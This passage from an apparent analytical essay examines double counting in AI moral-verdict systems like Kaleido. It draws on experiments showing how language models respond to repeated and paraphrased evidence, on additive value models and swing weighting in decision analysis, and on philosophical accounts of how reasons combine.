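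#### Paraphrases and new evidence

Restatements in moral lists are usually paraphrases. In the news experiment, three different wordings persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three identical reports did (100% against 76%), while the identical reports persuaded Llama 3.2 more. A filter that catches only exact repeats could therefore miss the kind of repetition that influences some models most.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models controversial yes-or-no questions along with documents opposing their initial answers. The documents were either paraphrases of one document or distinct documents that made separate arguments. Across four models, up to ten paraphrases reversed 69.8% to 76.5% of answers, and up to ten distinct documents reversed 62.9% to 67.6%. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents reversed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases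 overtook them as the number grew.

This doesn't prove that the models mistook paraphrases for independent support. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were extracts from web pages, most of which had weak evidence, so some of the difference could come from clearer writing. The effect also shrank when the model was first shown one document on each side, and Llama 3.1 70B then gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases. Moral lists often contain considerations on both sides, so the smaller effect may be the better guide to them.

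In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran another experiment, which included the control that the clone test needs. They wrote fictional disputes in which the model could trace each report to an original record. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same record, and then gave the second speaker a separate record. Only the last step added evidence. Each figure is the further change in the models' choices, in percentage points.

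| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | -23.0 | -1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | -2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |

The models differed so much that a result from one is a poor guide to another. GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal pattern, as it barely responded to repetition and responded strongly to new evidence. The two steps that added no new evidence had as much combined effect on Claude Opus 4.7 as the separate record did. GPT-6 Sol moved in the opposite direction when a report was only repeated.

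Models may also discount later evidence in general. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than their separate effects would suggest. This discounting works against overcounting, but it doesn't show that models detect overlap, because a model could discount a new reason as much as a repeated one.

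#### Partial overlap

Most of these experiments can show that a model responded to a copy, but not how much a partly new report should have counted. Shao and colleagues designed a task where that question has an exact answer. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models the figures. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source should count as 0.53 of an independent report, and a third as 0.18. At a correlation of 1, neither should count at all.

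Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability to within 0.001 in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, while GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the starting probability.

In a further test, the experimenters replaced one report with a verbatim copy, a paraphrase or a new report from the same source. The two stronger models changed their answers by exactly the right amount for the new report and treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically. A moral verdict system should show the same pattern for clones, paraphrases and new considerations.

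Still, the task was much easier than weighing a moral list, because the prompt gave figures for how the reports depended on each other. When verbal descriptions replaced those figures, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some of that decline was unavoidable, since the models no longer had the numbers. A moral list usually has neither numbers nor descriptions of overlap, and no formula can supply the correct $s$ for a right to self-determination.

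#### Instructions and self-reports

Telling a model not to double count gives mixed results. When Schuster and colleagues told models that simple repetition should not influence their choice, the effect shrank, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for the government source. In the news experiment, a note saying that all the reports reprinted one wire story had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every false claim, including those it would have accepted from a single report, but also the true claims about invented people.

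Shao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they told models to use only the first report from each source. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when reports from the same source were fully dependent. But when the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol became less accurate because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Telling a system to "count each moral concern once" could likewise make it ignore separate reasons that sound alike. The control with a new consideration would detect this.

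Removing items is a more reliable test than asking the model what influenced it. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents. In logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. A model might therefore recognise that two items restate autonomy and still let both affect its verdict.

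## When decision analysis permits adding scores

Adding scores for different kinds of concerns can be legitimate, and decision analysts know fairly precisely when it is. They have done it for decades in multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways that matter. The field's standard model is a weighted sum much like Kaleido's, but it is valid only under certain conditions, and a list of considerations that states autonomy three times can violate them.

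### The additive value model

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains the method with a buyer who is choosing between five houses. The buyer scores each house on four criteria, giving 0 to the worst of the five and 100 to the best. Each criterion also gets a weight. The value of a house is then

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the house's level on criterion $i$, $v_i(x_i)$ is the score for that level, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. This is the additive value model. The table gives Morton's scores and weights, with the resulting totals in the last column.

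| House | Cost (weight 1.00) | Closeness to centre (0.85) | Character (0.30) | Size (0.50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173 |
| 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 143 |

House 2 comes first because it does fairly well on everything.

The scores get their meaning from trade-offs. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, describe a consultant looking for an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%, so the two changes are worth the same to him. Suppose the share would then have to rise from 78% to 88% to make up for the same five minutes. The step from 70% to 78% is then worth as much as the step from 78% to 88%, and the analyst has begun to measure client access in units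 of commuting time. This works only if the five minutes are worth the same whether the share starts at 70% or 78%.

### Preferential independence

The general version of that requirement is preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if preferences between options that differ only within the group never depend on the levels the options share elsewhere. In symbols, with $I$ for the group, $z$ and $z'$ for levels of all the other criteria, and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as":

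$$(y_I, z) \succsim (x_I, z) \text{ for some } z \;\Rightarrow\; (y_I, z') \succsim (x_I, z') \text{ for every } z'$$

Criteria are mutually preferentially independent if, for every possible group of them, preferences within the group do not depend on how the options score on the other criteria. For a house buyer, this means, for example, that she would pay the same extra amount for a larger house in the centre as on the outskirts. Diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish do not meet the condition, because their preference between the wines depends on the food. According to the current British government guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a practical warning sign is that someone answers a question about one criterion with "it depends" and then names another.

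The central theorem connects this condition to the sum. As Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state it, an additive value function for three or more criteria exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the technical conditions behind that short statement:

- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).
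- At least three criteria are essential, meaning that a change in each of them sometimes matters.
- Restricted solvability holds. If one level of a criterion makes an option better than some alternative and another level makes it worse, a level exists that makes the two equally good.
- The Archimedean condition holds. Enough equal steps on a criterion will eventually exceed any given gap on it, so no difference is infinitely larger than another.

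These conditions exclude some moral views. The method builds its scores from rates of exchange between considerations, and someone who thinks that no amount of convenience can outweigh a right has no such rate between the two.

They also assume finely graded criteria. When each criterion has only a few levels, independence is still necessary for adding scores but no longer sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options on two criteria with three levels each. The ranking passes every independence check, but no set of scores can reproduce it as a sum. For a finite list of options, each judgment that one option is better than another can be written as an inequality between sums of unknown scores. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then determine whether any scores satisfy all the inequalities. A developer could run this test on people's moral comparisons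 before deciding to add scores.

Two criteria are a separate case. Independence then requires only that the ranking of levels on each criterion stays the same whatever the level of the other, which is too weak to guarantee a sum. The extra requirement is the Thomsen condition. Write $(x_1, x_2)$ for an option with level $x_1$ on the first criterion and $x_2$ on the second, and $\sim$ for "equally good":

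$$(x_1, x_2) \sim (y_1, y_2) \text{ and } (y_1, z_2) \sim (z_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (x_1, z_2) \sim (z_1, y_2)$$

Any sum has this property. If we write the first two statements as equations between sums, add the equations and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, we get the third. The two-criteria case matters here because merging the three autonomy items in the car-keys list leaves only safety and autonomy. A developer who has removed every duplicate therefore still can't rely on independence alone to justify adding scores.

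#### Rankings and differences

The theorem guarantees scores whose totals rank the options correctly, but the size of the gaps between those totals may mean nothing.

Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. These preferences are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives identically. But suppose an analyst asks for the quality level halfway between 0.2 and 1.0. The natural answer is 0.6, but the halfway point on the logarithmic scale is about 0.45. An analyst who adds scores based on the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order.

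The natural answers fail because this person values better health more in a longer life. Scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer observe that most practitioners assume this without saying so. A moral verdict system that scores considerations separately makes the same assumption. It also uses the size and sign of the total, which a ranking alone does not provide.

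### An example in which adding fails

Suppose an option's value depends on how far it respects the father's autonomy ($a$), how far it respects his self-determination ($s$) and how safe it is ($w$), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that autonomy and self-determination are two routes to one good, so that fully achieving either leaves nothing for the other to add:

$$v(a, s, w) = \max(a, s) + w$$

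Options A and B have the same level of autonomy. Option A has $s = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, and option B has $s = 0$ and $w = 0.6$.

| Shared level of autonomy | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 1.5 | 0.6 | A |
| $a = 1$ | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |

Self-determination is well worth a small loss of safety when autonomy is at 0, but it changes nothing when autonomy is already at its highest level, so the slightly safer option is then better. The trade-off between $s$ and $w$ therefore depends on $a$, which violates mutual preferential independence.

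No choice of weights can repair the three-item sum. In any additive model, the score for autonomy is the same for both options and cancels out of the comparison. The first row would then require

$$v_s(1) + v_w(0.5) > v_s(0) + v_w(0.6)$$

and the second row would require the opposite.

Rodrigues, Montibeller and colleagues use a quicker check in *Modelling Multicriteria Value Interactions with Reasoning Maps*. They fix a "neutral" and a "good" level on each of two criteria and ask whether moving from neutral to good on one is worth the same at both levels of the other. Here, raising $s$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when $a$ is 0 and nothing when $a$ is 1, so difference independence fails too.

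Replacing the two overlapping criteria with one, $m = \max(a, s)$, does work, because $m + w$ is a proper sum. Morton gives the everyday example of a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares less about the pool if there is a park. She wants somewhere to exercise, and using a single criterion for that removes the problem.

The example has an important limit, which is that it lets autonomy and self-determination vary separately. If self-determination were only another word for autonomy, no option could have $s = 1$ and $a = 0$, and the first row's comparison could never arise. Every possible option would have $a = s$, so that

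$$\max(a, s) + w = a + w = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}s + w$$

and a sum over all three items, with half weight on each of the first two, would be exactly right. The theorem does not cover this situation, because it assumes that every combination of levels is possible. So a pure restatement need not make addition illegitimate. It makes the usual weights wrong, which is a different fault with a different remedy.

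### Same meaning, correlation and interdependence

People often run together three relations between criteria, although only one of them rules out a sum altogether.

| Relation | Example | Can the scores be added? |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria mean the same | Accidents prevented by a road scheme, and the money value of preventing them | Only if they share a single weight or one of them is dropped |
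| The scores are correlated across cases | A new drug's medical need and its commercial value | Yes |
| The value of one depends on the level of the other | The length of a life and its quality | No, unless the criteria are redefined |

The examples of the road scheme and the drug come from the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual. Drugs that meet a great medical need tend to sell well, so the manual proposes a test for whether scoring both medical need and financial return is double counting. The test compares two compounds that have the same development cost and expected financial return, and differ only in that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need matters to it beyond the money, and both criteria belong in the sum however closely their scores move together. A company that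 cared only about profit would be indifferent between the compounds, and adding both scores would count the same thing twice.

The test also applies to moral considerations. Lies often upset people, so dishonesty and distress will be correlated. We can find out whether they are separate considerations by comparing two acts that cause equal distress, only one of which deceives anybody. Someone who objects more to the deceptive act gives dishonesty weight beyond the distress it causes.

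Correlation is therefore a poor test of whether two scores can be added. Scores for dishonesty and distress may be fine to add even though the two are correlated. Parks and swimming pools could be uncorrelated across a city, but the buyer would still care less about one when she has the other, so their scores should not be added.

Criteria can also be interdependent without overlapping. Extra years of life are worth more in good health, and zero extra years are worth nothing at any level of health, so health economists multiply length by quality to get the quality-adjusted life year. Years and health reinforce each other, whereas the park and the pool are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Double counting is a problem of the second kind, and when the criteria cannot be merged, it calls for a non-additive model that subtracts the overlap.

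### Non-redundancy and fundamental objectives

Independent criteria can still restate each other, so decision analysts list non-redundancy as a separate requirement. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the field's standard text, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa list the properties of a good set of criteria. As Morton presents the list, the criteria should distinguish between the options, cover everything that matters, be few, not duplicate each other, and be preferentially independent.

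The Department for Communities and Local Government is more optimistic about the independence check. It argues in its manual that the check will expose double counting, because a person scoring a criterion that repeats another will want to look back at the first score. This is plausible for vague criteria that partly overlap, but less so for exact restatements. Anyone can score a house's distance from the centre in miles and then in kilometres without looking back or feeling that "it depends". A model that scores one item at a time also has no earlier score to look back at. A developer should therefore check for redundancy directly.

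One way to avoid double counting is to separate fundamental objectives from means. In *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007), Keeney writes that the fundamental objectives of a decision should define why the decision maker is interested in it. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve something else. The British manual suggests asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is no more to say. A car buyer may care about side bars because they reduce injuries in a crash, and about good brakes because they make a crash less likely. The answers end at staying alive and unhurt, which are the fundamental objectives.

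In the car-keys case, a list might include keeping the father off the road, preventing a collision, and protecting people from injury. These are different states of affairs, so a filter that looks for similar wording could easily keep all three. But if the daughter wants him off the road only to prevent a collision, and wants to prevent a collision only because people could get hurt, adding their scores counts one concern three times. Reorganising the value, right and duty headings would not remove this repetition, because the headings don't cause it.

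A means can also serve two separate ends. Rodrigues and colleagues draw maps with arrows from means to ends, and remove redundant intermediate steps to avoid double counting. In one of their examples, launching new products raises a company's profit and reduces its exposure to a single market. Both benefits should be scored because they are different, but scoring the launch as well would count them again.

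When analysts break a broad objective into parts, they can end up listing means alongside ends again. The Government Analysis Function advises that the parts should be different cases of the objective, not different ways of achieving it. For example, a training centre's capacity can be divided into indoor and outdoor capacity, but the number of trainers should not be a third part, because hiring trainers is one way to increase capacity.

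Rights and duties fit this scheme less neatly than brakes and trainers. If the daughter is asked why she cares about respecting her father's choices, she might say that it lets him run his own life, in which case she cares about it for the sake of his autonomy. Or she might say that the choices are his to make and that there is no further reason. Either answer is acceptable in decision analysis, because its purpose is to represent what the decision maker cares about. Whether her answer is a good one is a question for moral philosophy.

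The manual also allows analysts to show one effect from several angles, so that everyone understands the decision, as long as they remove the repetition before making the choice. A moral verdict system like Kaleido could likewise display autonomy as a value, a right and a duty but count it only once in the total. Where the criteria have no explicit weights, the manual advises keeping the number of criteria on each topic roughly in line with the topic's importance. This advice applies directly to Kaleido, because its lists are close to unweighted.

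### Swing weighting

How much a double-counted consideration distorts the verdict depends on the weights, so it matters how people set them. Decision analysts reject the obvious method, which is to ask how important each criterion is. Morton calls such questions meaningless. Nobody can say whether saving money or saving lives matters more until they know how much money and how many lives.

Swing weighting replaces that question with one about specific changes. A swing is a change from the worst level of a criterion to the best, and the criterion's weight reflects the value of that change. In Morton's version, the buyer imagines owning a house that is worst on everything: it costs £220,000, lies in the outermost of three zones, has no character, and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve one feature at a time.

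1. The buyer chooses which swing she wants most. She picks the cut in price to £120,000, which gets a weight of 1.
2. She ranks the remaining swings. The move to the central zone comes next, then the increase to 700 square feet, then character.
3. She judges how much each swing is worth as a fraction of the first, which gives the weights of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30 in the table above.

The weight of a consideration depends on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how important it is in general. If five cars differ in price by only £200, price should get little weight in the choice between them, even if the buyer cares a lot about money. Safety can get a low weight for the same reason if all the cars are about equally safe.

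#### Duplicates with the whole list in view

Suppose the buyer's list also includes "a short journey to the centre", which for these five houses is the same as closeness. If the new criterion gets the same scores and the full weight of 0.85, House 1 rises from 148.5 to 233.5 and House 2 from 173 to 232.5. House 1 now wins by one point because the sum counts its central location twice.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1, as is standard practice, would not prevent this, because location's share of the total weight still rises from 32% to 49%.

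The duplicate becomes harmless if the two items share the weight that location deserves. When $k$ items always receive the same score $v$, their joint contribution is

$$(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k)\,v$$

so all that matters is that the weights add up to the proper weight for the concern. Splitting 0.85 into 0.50 and 0.35 keeps House 2 ahead with its original total of 173, and so would any other split. In the car-keys case, autonomy's proper contribution is -0.6 if the other two items only restate it. Contributions of -0.3, -0.2 and -0.1 from the three items would leave the verdict at +0.3, exactly where it stood before the list grew.

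A buyer who looks at the whole list can see that once the godmother has moved the house to the centre, a short journey is no longer worth a wish, because the journey is already short.

But the procedure reveals the duplicate only if the buyer considers the swings together. The usual instruction is to consider each swing with every other criterion at its worst level. In the $\max(a, s) + w$ example, raising autonomy alone from there adds 1, and so does raising self-determination alone. Both would get full weight, and an option that achieves both would score 2 when its true value is 1. The buyer can guard against this by also asking how much the two swings are worth together. If the answer is less than the sum of their separate values, the criteria overlap. Even people who see the whole list often fail to reduce the weights enough when one criterion is split into several.

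If each item is scored in isolation, the three autonomy items cannot share one weight, because the score for autonomy would have to fall when a right to self-determination joins the list. Scores like Kaleido's cannot change in this way, however accurate they are. Correcting for the overlap therefore requires changing the list or adjusting the weights after scoring.

### From comparing options to judging one act

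Decision analysis compares options, while a moral verdict system often judges a single act by whether its total is above or below zero. In the additive value model, zero usually has no special meaning. House 4, at 500 square feet, scores 0 for size only because it is the smallest of the five. Adding 50 points to every house's size score would not change the order of the houses, but the same kind of shift could turn a negative moral verdict into a positive one.

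A verdict on one act makes sense as a disguised comparison with an alternative. For problems that involve accepting or rejecting a proposal, Morton recommends including "do nothing" as an option and setting its score on each criterion to zero. The total for an act is then the difference between doing it and not doing it:

$$v(\text{act}) - v(\text{nothing}) = \sum_i w_i\,[v_i(\text{act}) - v_i(\text{nothing})]$$

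Any constant added to a criterion's scores cancels out when one option's score is subtracted from another's, so the sign of the difference shows which option does better on that criterion. On this reading, the -0.6 for autonomy in the car-keys case is the autonomy lost if the daughter hides the keys instead of leaving them where they are. Kaleido's valence, which reflects the model's confidence in a label, does not measure such a difference.

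The choice of baseline can decide the verdict. Suppose the daughter could also arrange lifts for her father, scoring +0.7 for safety and -0.1 for autonomy, a total of +0.6. Hiding the keys, at +0.3, is better than doing nothing but worse than arranging lifts. A system that scores one act at a time would give hiding the keys a positive verdict without comparing it with arranging lifts, whereas an analyst would list both options at the start.

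Zero can also be given other meanings. When options arrive one after another, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests fixed scales, on which 0 can stand for the lowest acceptable level of a criterion and 100 for the highest feasible one. An option that scores below 0 on any criterion is rejected whatever its other merits, so this zero is a minimum standard rather than a balance point. Rodrigues and colleagues use scales with a neutral level at 0, attractive levels above it and unattractive ones below. This is closer to a moral valence, but someone still has to decide what counts as neutral for each consideration. For autonomy, it could be the father's present freedom or an average adult's.

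None of these baselines removes double counting, and judging acts one at a time can make it worse. Suppose the daughter can either hide the keys or sell the car, and both restrict her father's autonomy equally. Counting autonomy more than once then lowers both totals by the same amount, so it can't change which option scores higher. But if each act is judged separately against doing nothing, the repeated counts lower only the act's score, and both verdicts can turn negative.

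In decision analysis, the numbers represent the judgments of identifiable people, who can revise them when a result looks wrong. The Government Analysis Function describes the output as the choice that follows if those people stay consistent with their stated preferences. The theorem likewise shows only when a coherent set of preferences can be expressed as a sum, and a person with objectionable preferences can meet its conditions as easily as anyone else. Even if a moral verdict system met every condition, its designers would still need a separate reason to think its weights were right.

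## When two reasons carry separate weight

A decision analyst can represent autonomy and self-determination as two concerns or as one, but can't tell the daughter which is correct. Moral philosophers approach that question by asking how reasons combine. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Philosophers usually picture reasons on a pair of scales, with those for the action in one pan and those against it in the other.

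Some reasons clearly add up. Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), imagines a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor the meal alone would justify the toll, but the two together would. If the toll has a strength of 25, the film 20 and the meal 15, each reason to cross is weaker than the toll, but their sum of 35 is stronger. Philosophers call several reasons for the same act, taken together, the accrual of those reasons.

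Other reasons do not add up. In *“Adding Up” Reasons* (2021), Nair quotes a case from the economist Itai Sher in which a doctor proposes a treatment. One reason to take it is that it would prolong the patient's life by at least one year. Another is that it would prolong the patient's life by at least two years. Both are true, but adding their weights counts the first year twice.

*Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (Sher 2018) gives a formal model of weight that can express the difference. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains it, a reason's weight for one act over another is how much learning the reason raises the first act's expected advantage. Suppose the treatment is equally likely to add zero, one or two years, and each year is worth 1.

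| What the patient learns | Expected gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0 | |
| At least one year | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At least two years | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both facts | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The separate weights add up to 1.5, but the two facts together have a weight of only 1.0. In symbols, with $w(R_2 \mid R_1)$ for the weight of the second reason once the patient knows the first,

$$w(R_1 \text{ and } R_2) = w(R_1) + w(R_2 \mid R_1)$$

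The weights of two reasons can be added only if learning one reason leaves the weight of the other unchanged. "At least one year" has a weight of 0.5 on its own, but 0 for a patient who already knows about the two years.

This states exactly what separate weight means, but it can be applied only once someone has supplied the values. The example gives each year a value of 1. Nobody has a similar figure for how much a right to self-determination matters once autonomy is on the list, so philosophers have looked for an explanation of why some reasons share a weight.

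### Derivative reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, nobody now believes that reasons always combine by simple addition. In one standard counterexample, from the philosopher John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they can be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Nair adds a version of the bridge case in which the film and the meal are at the same time. Both are still reasons to cross, but the traveller can enjoy only one, so together they are no stronger a reason than the film alone, and the toll outweighs them.

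Nair's explanation uses the distinction between derivative and non-derivative reasons. Suppose you have promised to meet Mark for lunch and can get there only by train. You have a reason to take the train only because you have a reason to meet Mark, so your reason to take the train is derivative. Nair proposes that addition is reliable only for non-derivative reasons. The heat and the rain count against running only because of what they would do to the runner, so they are derivative, and the proposal does not require their weights to add up. If you would enjoy a film and have also promised to see it, neither reason depends on the other, and together they are stronger than either alone.

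Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, applies the distinction to double counting. A man could give several true reasons for taking his wife to hospital: she is in labour, the hospital is a safe place to give birth, and she is relying on him for transport. All three get their weight from the fact that taking her there is the most convenient way to ensure a safe birth. If the hospital were unsafe, her labour would stop being a reason to go there. Cullity says the three reasons do have weight, but that it is a mistake to add that weight to the weight of their source or to one another's.

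Nair admits that his proposal has an awkward gap, because it does not cover the bridge toll example. The film is a non-derivative reason to watch it, and crossing the bridge is only a means to watching it. The same goes for the meal, so both reasons to cross are derivative, yet they add. His first suggestion is to let reasons for different acts add if a person can do both. If doing one makes the other harder, he would discount the second reason by the probability of managing both.

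Another solution is to weigh whole plans instead of single steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Chris Tucker's rule of Restricted Addition, under which fundamental reasons add if they do not overlap and if they are reasons for maximal options, which are complete courses of action. The rule also holds background conditions fixed, such as whether someone made a promise under coercion. With the strengths above, staying at home scores 0, crossing for the film alone scores 20 - 25 = -5, crossing for the meal alone scores -10, and crossing for both scores +10. If the film and the meal clash, crossing for both is impossible and staying at home scores highest. The rule gives the right result in both versions of the case, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the reasons to cross the bridge are derivative.

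But Restricted Addition requires that the reasons not overlap, so anyone applying it still has to recognise overlap. Checking whether one reason derives from another will not always reveal it. For example, one reason not to shoot someone is that it would cause pain, and another is that it would cause severe pain. Neither seems more fundamental than the other, yet adding them would count the same pain twice.

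### Load-bearing reasons

Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar address overlap in defending the balancing model, the idea that reasons settle what to do by contributing weight for and against each option. Overlapping reasons appear to refute the model because it seems to require each reason to contribute weight independently of the others, as marbles do on a scale.

They reply that only load-bearing reasons are like marbles on a scale, each adding its own weight. A derivative reason counts in favour of an act because of its relation to a load-bearing reason, and draws attention to weight already on the scale. One of their examples is giving a treat to a dog called Pearl. The treat would make her happy, make her very happy, make a sentient creature happy, and make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. Any of these facts could justify giving it to her. But if a concern about her cholesterol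 slightly outweighs one of them, listing the other three does not change the verdict, because only one dog's happiness is at stake.

This answers the objection because the balancing model needs separate contributions only from the reasons being weighed. If only load-bearing reasons are weighed, overlap among the rest is harmless. This does not show that the balancing model is true, and Maguire and Snedegar don't claim it does. They also point out that people seldom double count in practice. A shopper who likes red things, for example, would not list "red" and "bright red" as two reasons to buy a toy letterbox.

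The distinction also explains how one fact can carry two weights. Going to the shop will let you buy doughnuts for yourself and your mother. If she phones to say she doesn't want any, half of the case for going disappears and the other half remains. Different news would remove each half, which is good evidence that they are separate contributions. Someone who counted facts instead of sources would find only one reason here.

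The doughnut example also shows that two reasons can each overlap with a third without overlapping with each other. The fact that you can buy doughnuts overlaps with your enjoyment and with your mother's, but your enjoyment does not overlap with hers. Merging all overlapping reasons would therefore combine two people's interests into one.

It is harder to say in general which reasons carry separate weight. Suppose that pressing a button gives Bill two vaccines, each of which fully protects him against the same disease. Each vaccine gives a reason to press the button, but getting both is no better than getting one. Now suppose that the second vaccine goes to Bob instead, or protects Bill against a different disease. In either case, it adds weight. The table compares how many separate weights there intuitively are with how many there would be under each of two possible principles.

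| What the button delivers | Intuitive number | "Prevents suffering" | "Prevents this person's suffering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vaccines for one disease, both to Bill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One vaccine each to Bill and Bob | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Vaccines for two diseases, both to Bill | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A principle that separated diseases as well as people would get all three right, but Maguire and Snedegar expect new cases to cause trouble for it. They think it is legitimate to use intuitions about overlap to choose the principle. That is a normal way to build a moral theory, but the theory can't then be an independent check on those intuitions.

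A philosopher who explains reasons by the good they promote can answer more easily by counting the goods. The first case has one protection for Bill, and each of the others has two protections. But goods can overlap too. Pearl's being happy and her being very happy are not two goods, so this approach needs its own account of which values are basic.

### Parfit's medicine

Moral lists often include an item that only sums up the others. *The buck passing account of value* (Stratton-Lake, 2017) quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* in which a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best. Parfit accepts that its being the best is a reason to take it, but holds that all the force of that reason comes from the facts that make it the best. It would therefore be odd to claim three reasons for taking it. A patient who added scores for "safest", "most effective" and "best"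 would be counting safety and effectiveness twice.

Stratton-Lake agrees that "best" adds nothing to the total, but doubts that it can then be a reason for a patient who knows the other facts. Being the best is a different fact from being the safest, so it ought to be a different reason, and a reason must have some weight. If it has none, it is hard to see how it counts in favour of taking the medicine, but if it has some, Parfit has to explain why that weight doesn't add to the rest. Saying that it inherits its weight from safety doesn't help much, because safety would then lose the weight it passed on.

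Philosophers have offered several replies:

- Mark Schroeder holds that weight belongs to sets of reasons, not to single reasons. If Ronnie likes dancing and a party will have dancing, each fact is a reason for him to go, but the pair is no weightier than either alone. Schroeder understands weight as the weight it is correct to give reasons in deliberation. Stratton-Lake objects that a jury should give no weight to inadmissible evidence, even if it is a strong reason to think the defendant guilty.
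- Cullity compares derivative reasons to body parts. Your arm has a weight, but you would be wrong to add it to the weight of your whole body. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a derivative reason is not a part of its source.
- Brown (2013), in *The Composition of Reasons*, treats reasons as parts that combine into a larger reason. Combining something with itself gives the same thing, so $x + x = x$. A computer likewise has a weight, but none beyond that of its components.

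Brown's view fits the medicine example well if "best" just means the combination of the facts that make the medicine best. It fits less well when one item on the list adds something to the others, as a right might add something to the value it protects.

Stratton-Lake suggests that a medicine's being the best can be a reason for a patient who does not know what makes it best. He compares this to muddy tyre tracks leading to a garage. The tracks are a reason to think that a car is inside, and so that someone is at home, but they give no further reason to a person who has already seen the car.

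The dispute over whether to call the extra item a reason makes no difference to the total, because nobody in it thinks that "best" adds weight once safety and effectiveness are counted. But the tyre tracks example suggests caution about deleting derivative items, because they are redundant only if the list already includes their source. If "best" is the only entry in the medicine's favour, deleting it would make the medicine's total too low.

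### Finding the source

Asking what explains a reason's force is a better way to find its source than asking which fact is more basic. Suppose you have promised your sister that you will make someone smile, and squirting water at Jack would make Jill smile. The fact that Jill would smile is more basic, since it explains why someone would smile. But you didn't promise to make Jill in particular smile, so the fact that someone would smile is the more basic reason. Maguire and Snedegar use this case to show that the more basic fact is not always the more basic reason.

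How far back the explanation goes depends on the moral theory. One philosopher might stop at the fact that the treat would make Pearl happy, while a utilitarian might stop at the fact that it would make a sentient creature happy. They can still agree that the treat has one benefit, so in easy cases like this one, people can count the weights correctly without first settling what ultimately matters.

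Two reasons can carry separate weight even when they appeal to the same kind of value. If pleasure is the only ultimate value, Joe's pleasure and Jack's are still two pleasures, so their weights add. The pleasures of a film and a meal add for the same reason. Two reasons overlap when they appeal to the same instance of value, such as one pleasure or one injury.

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, raises a more general objection to adding. In some cases, either of two factors is enough. If you promised your grandmother to give money to the homeless, and giving would also be kind, you ought to give for either reason or both. In other cases, both factors have to be present. A witness ought to confirm that a defendant plotted against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just. Keeling scores each factor as +1 if it is present and -1 if it is absent, multiplies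 it by a weight, and adds the results. If a person ought to act whenever the total is above zero, a case where either factor is enough requires

$$w_1 - w_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + w_2 > 0$$

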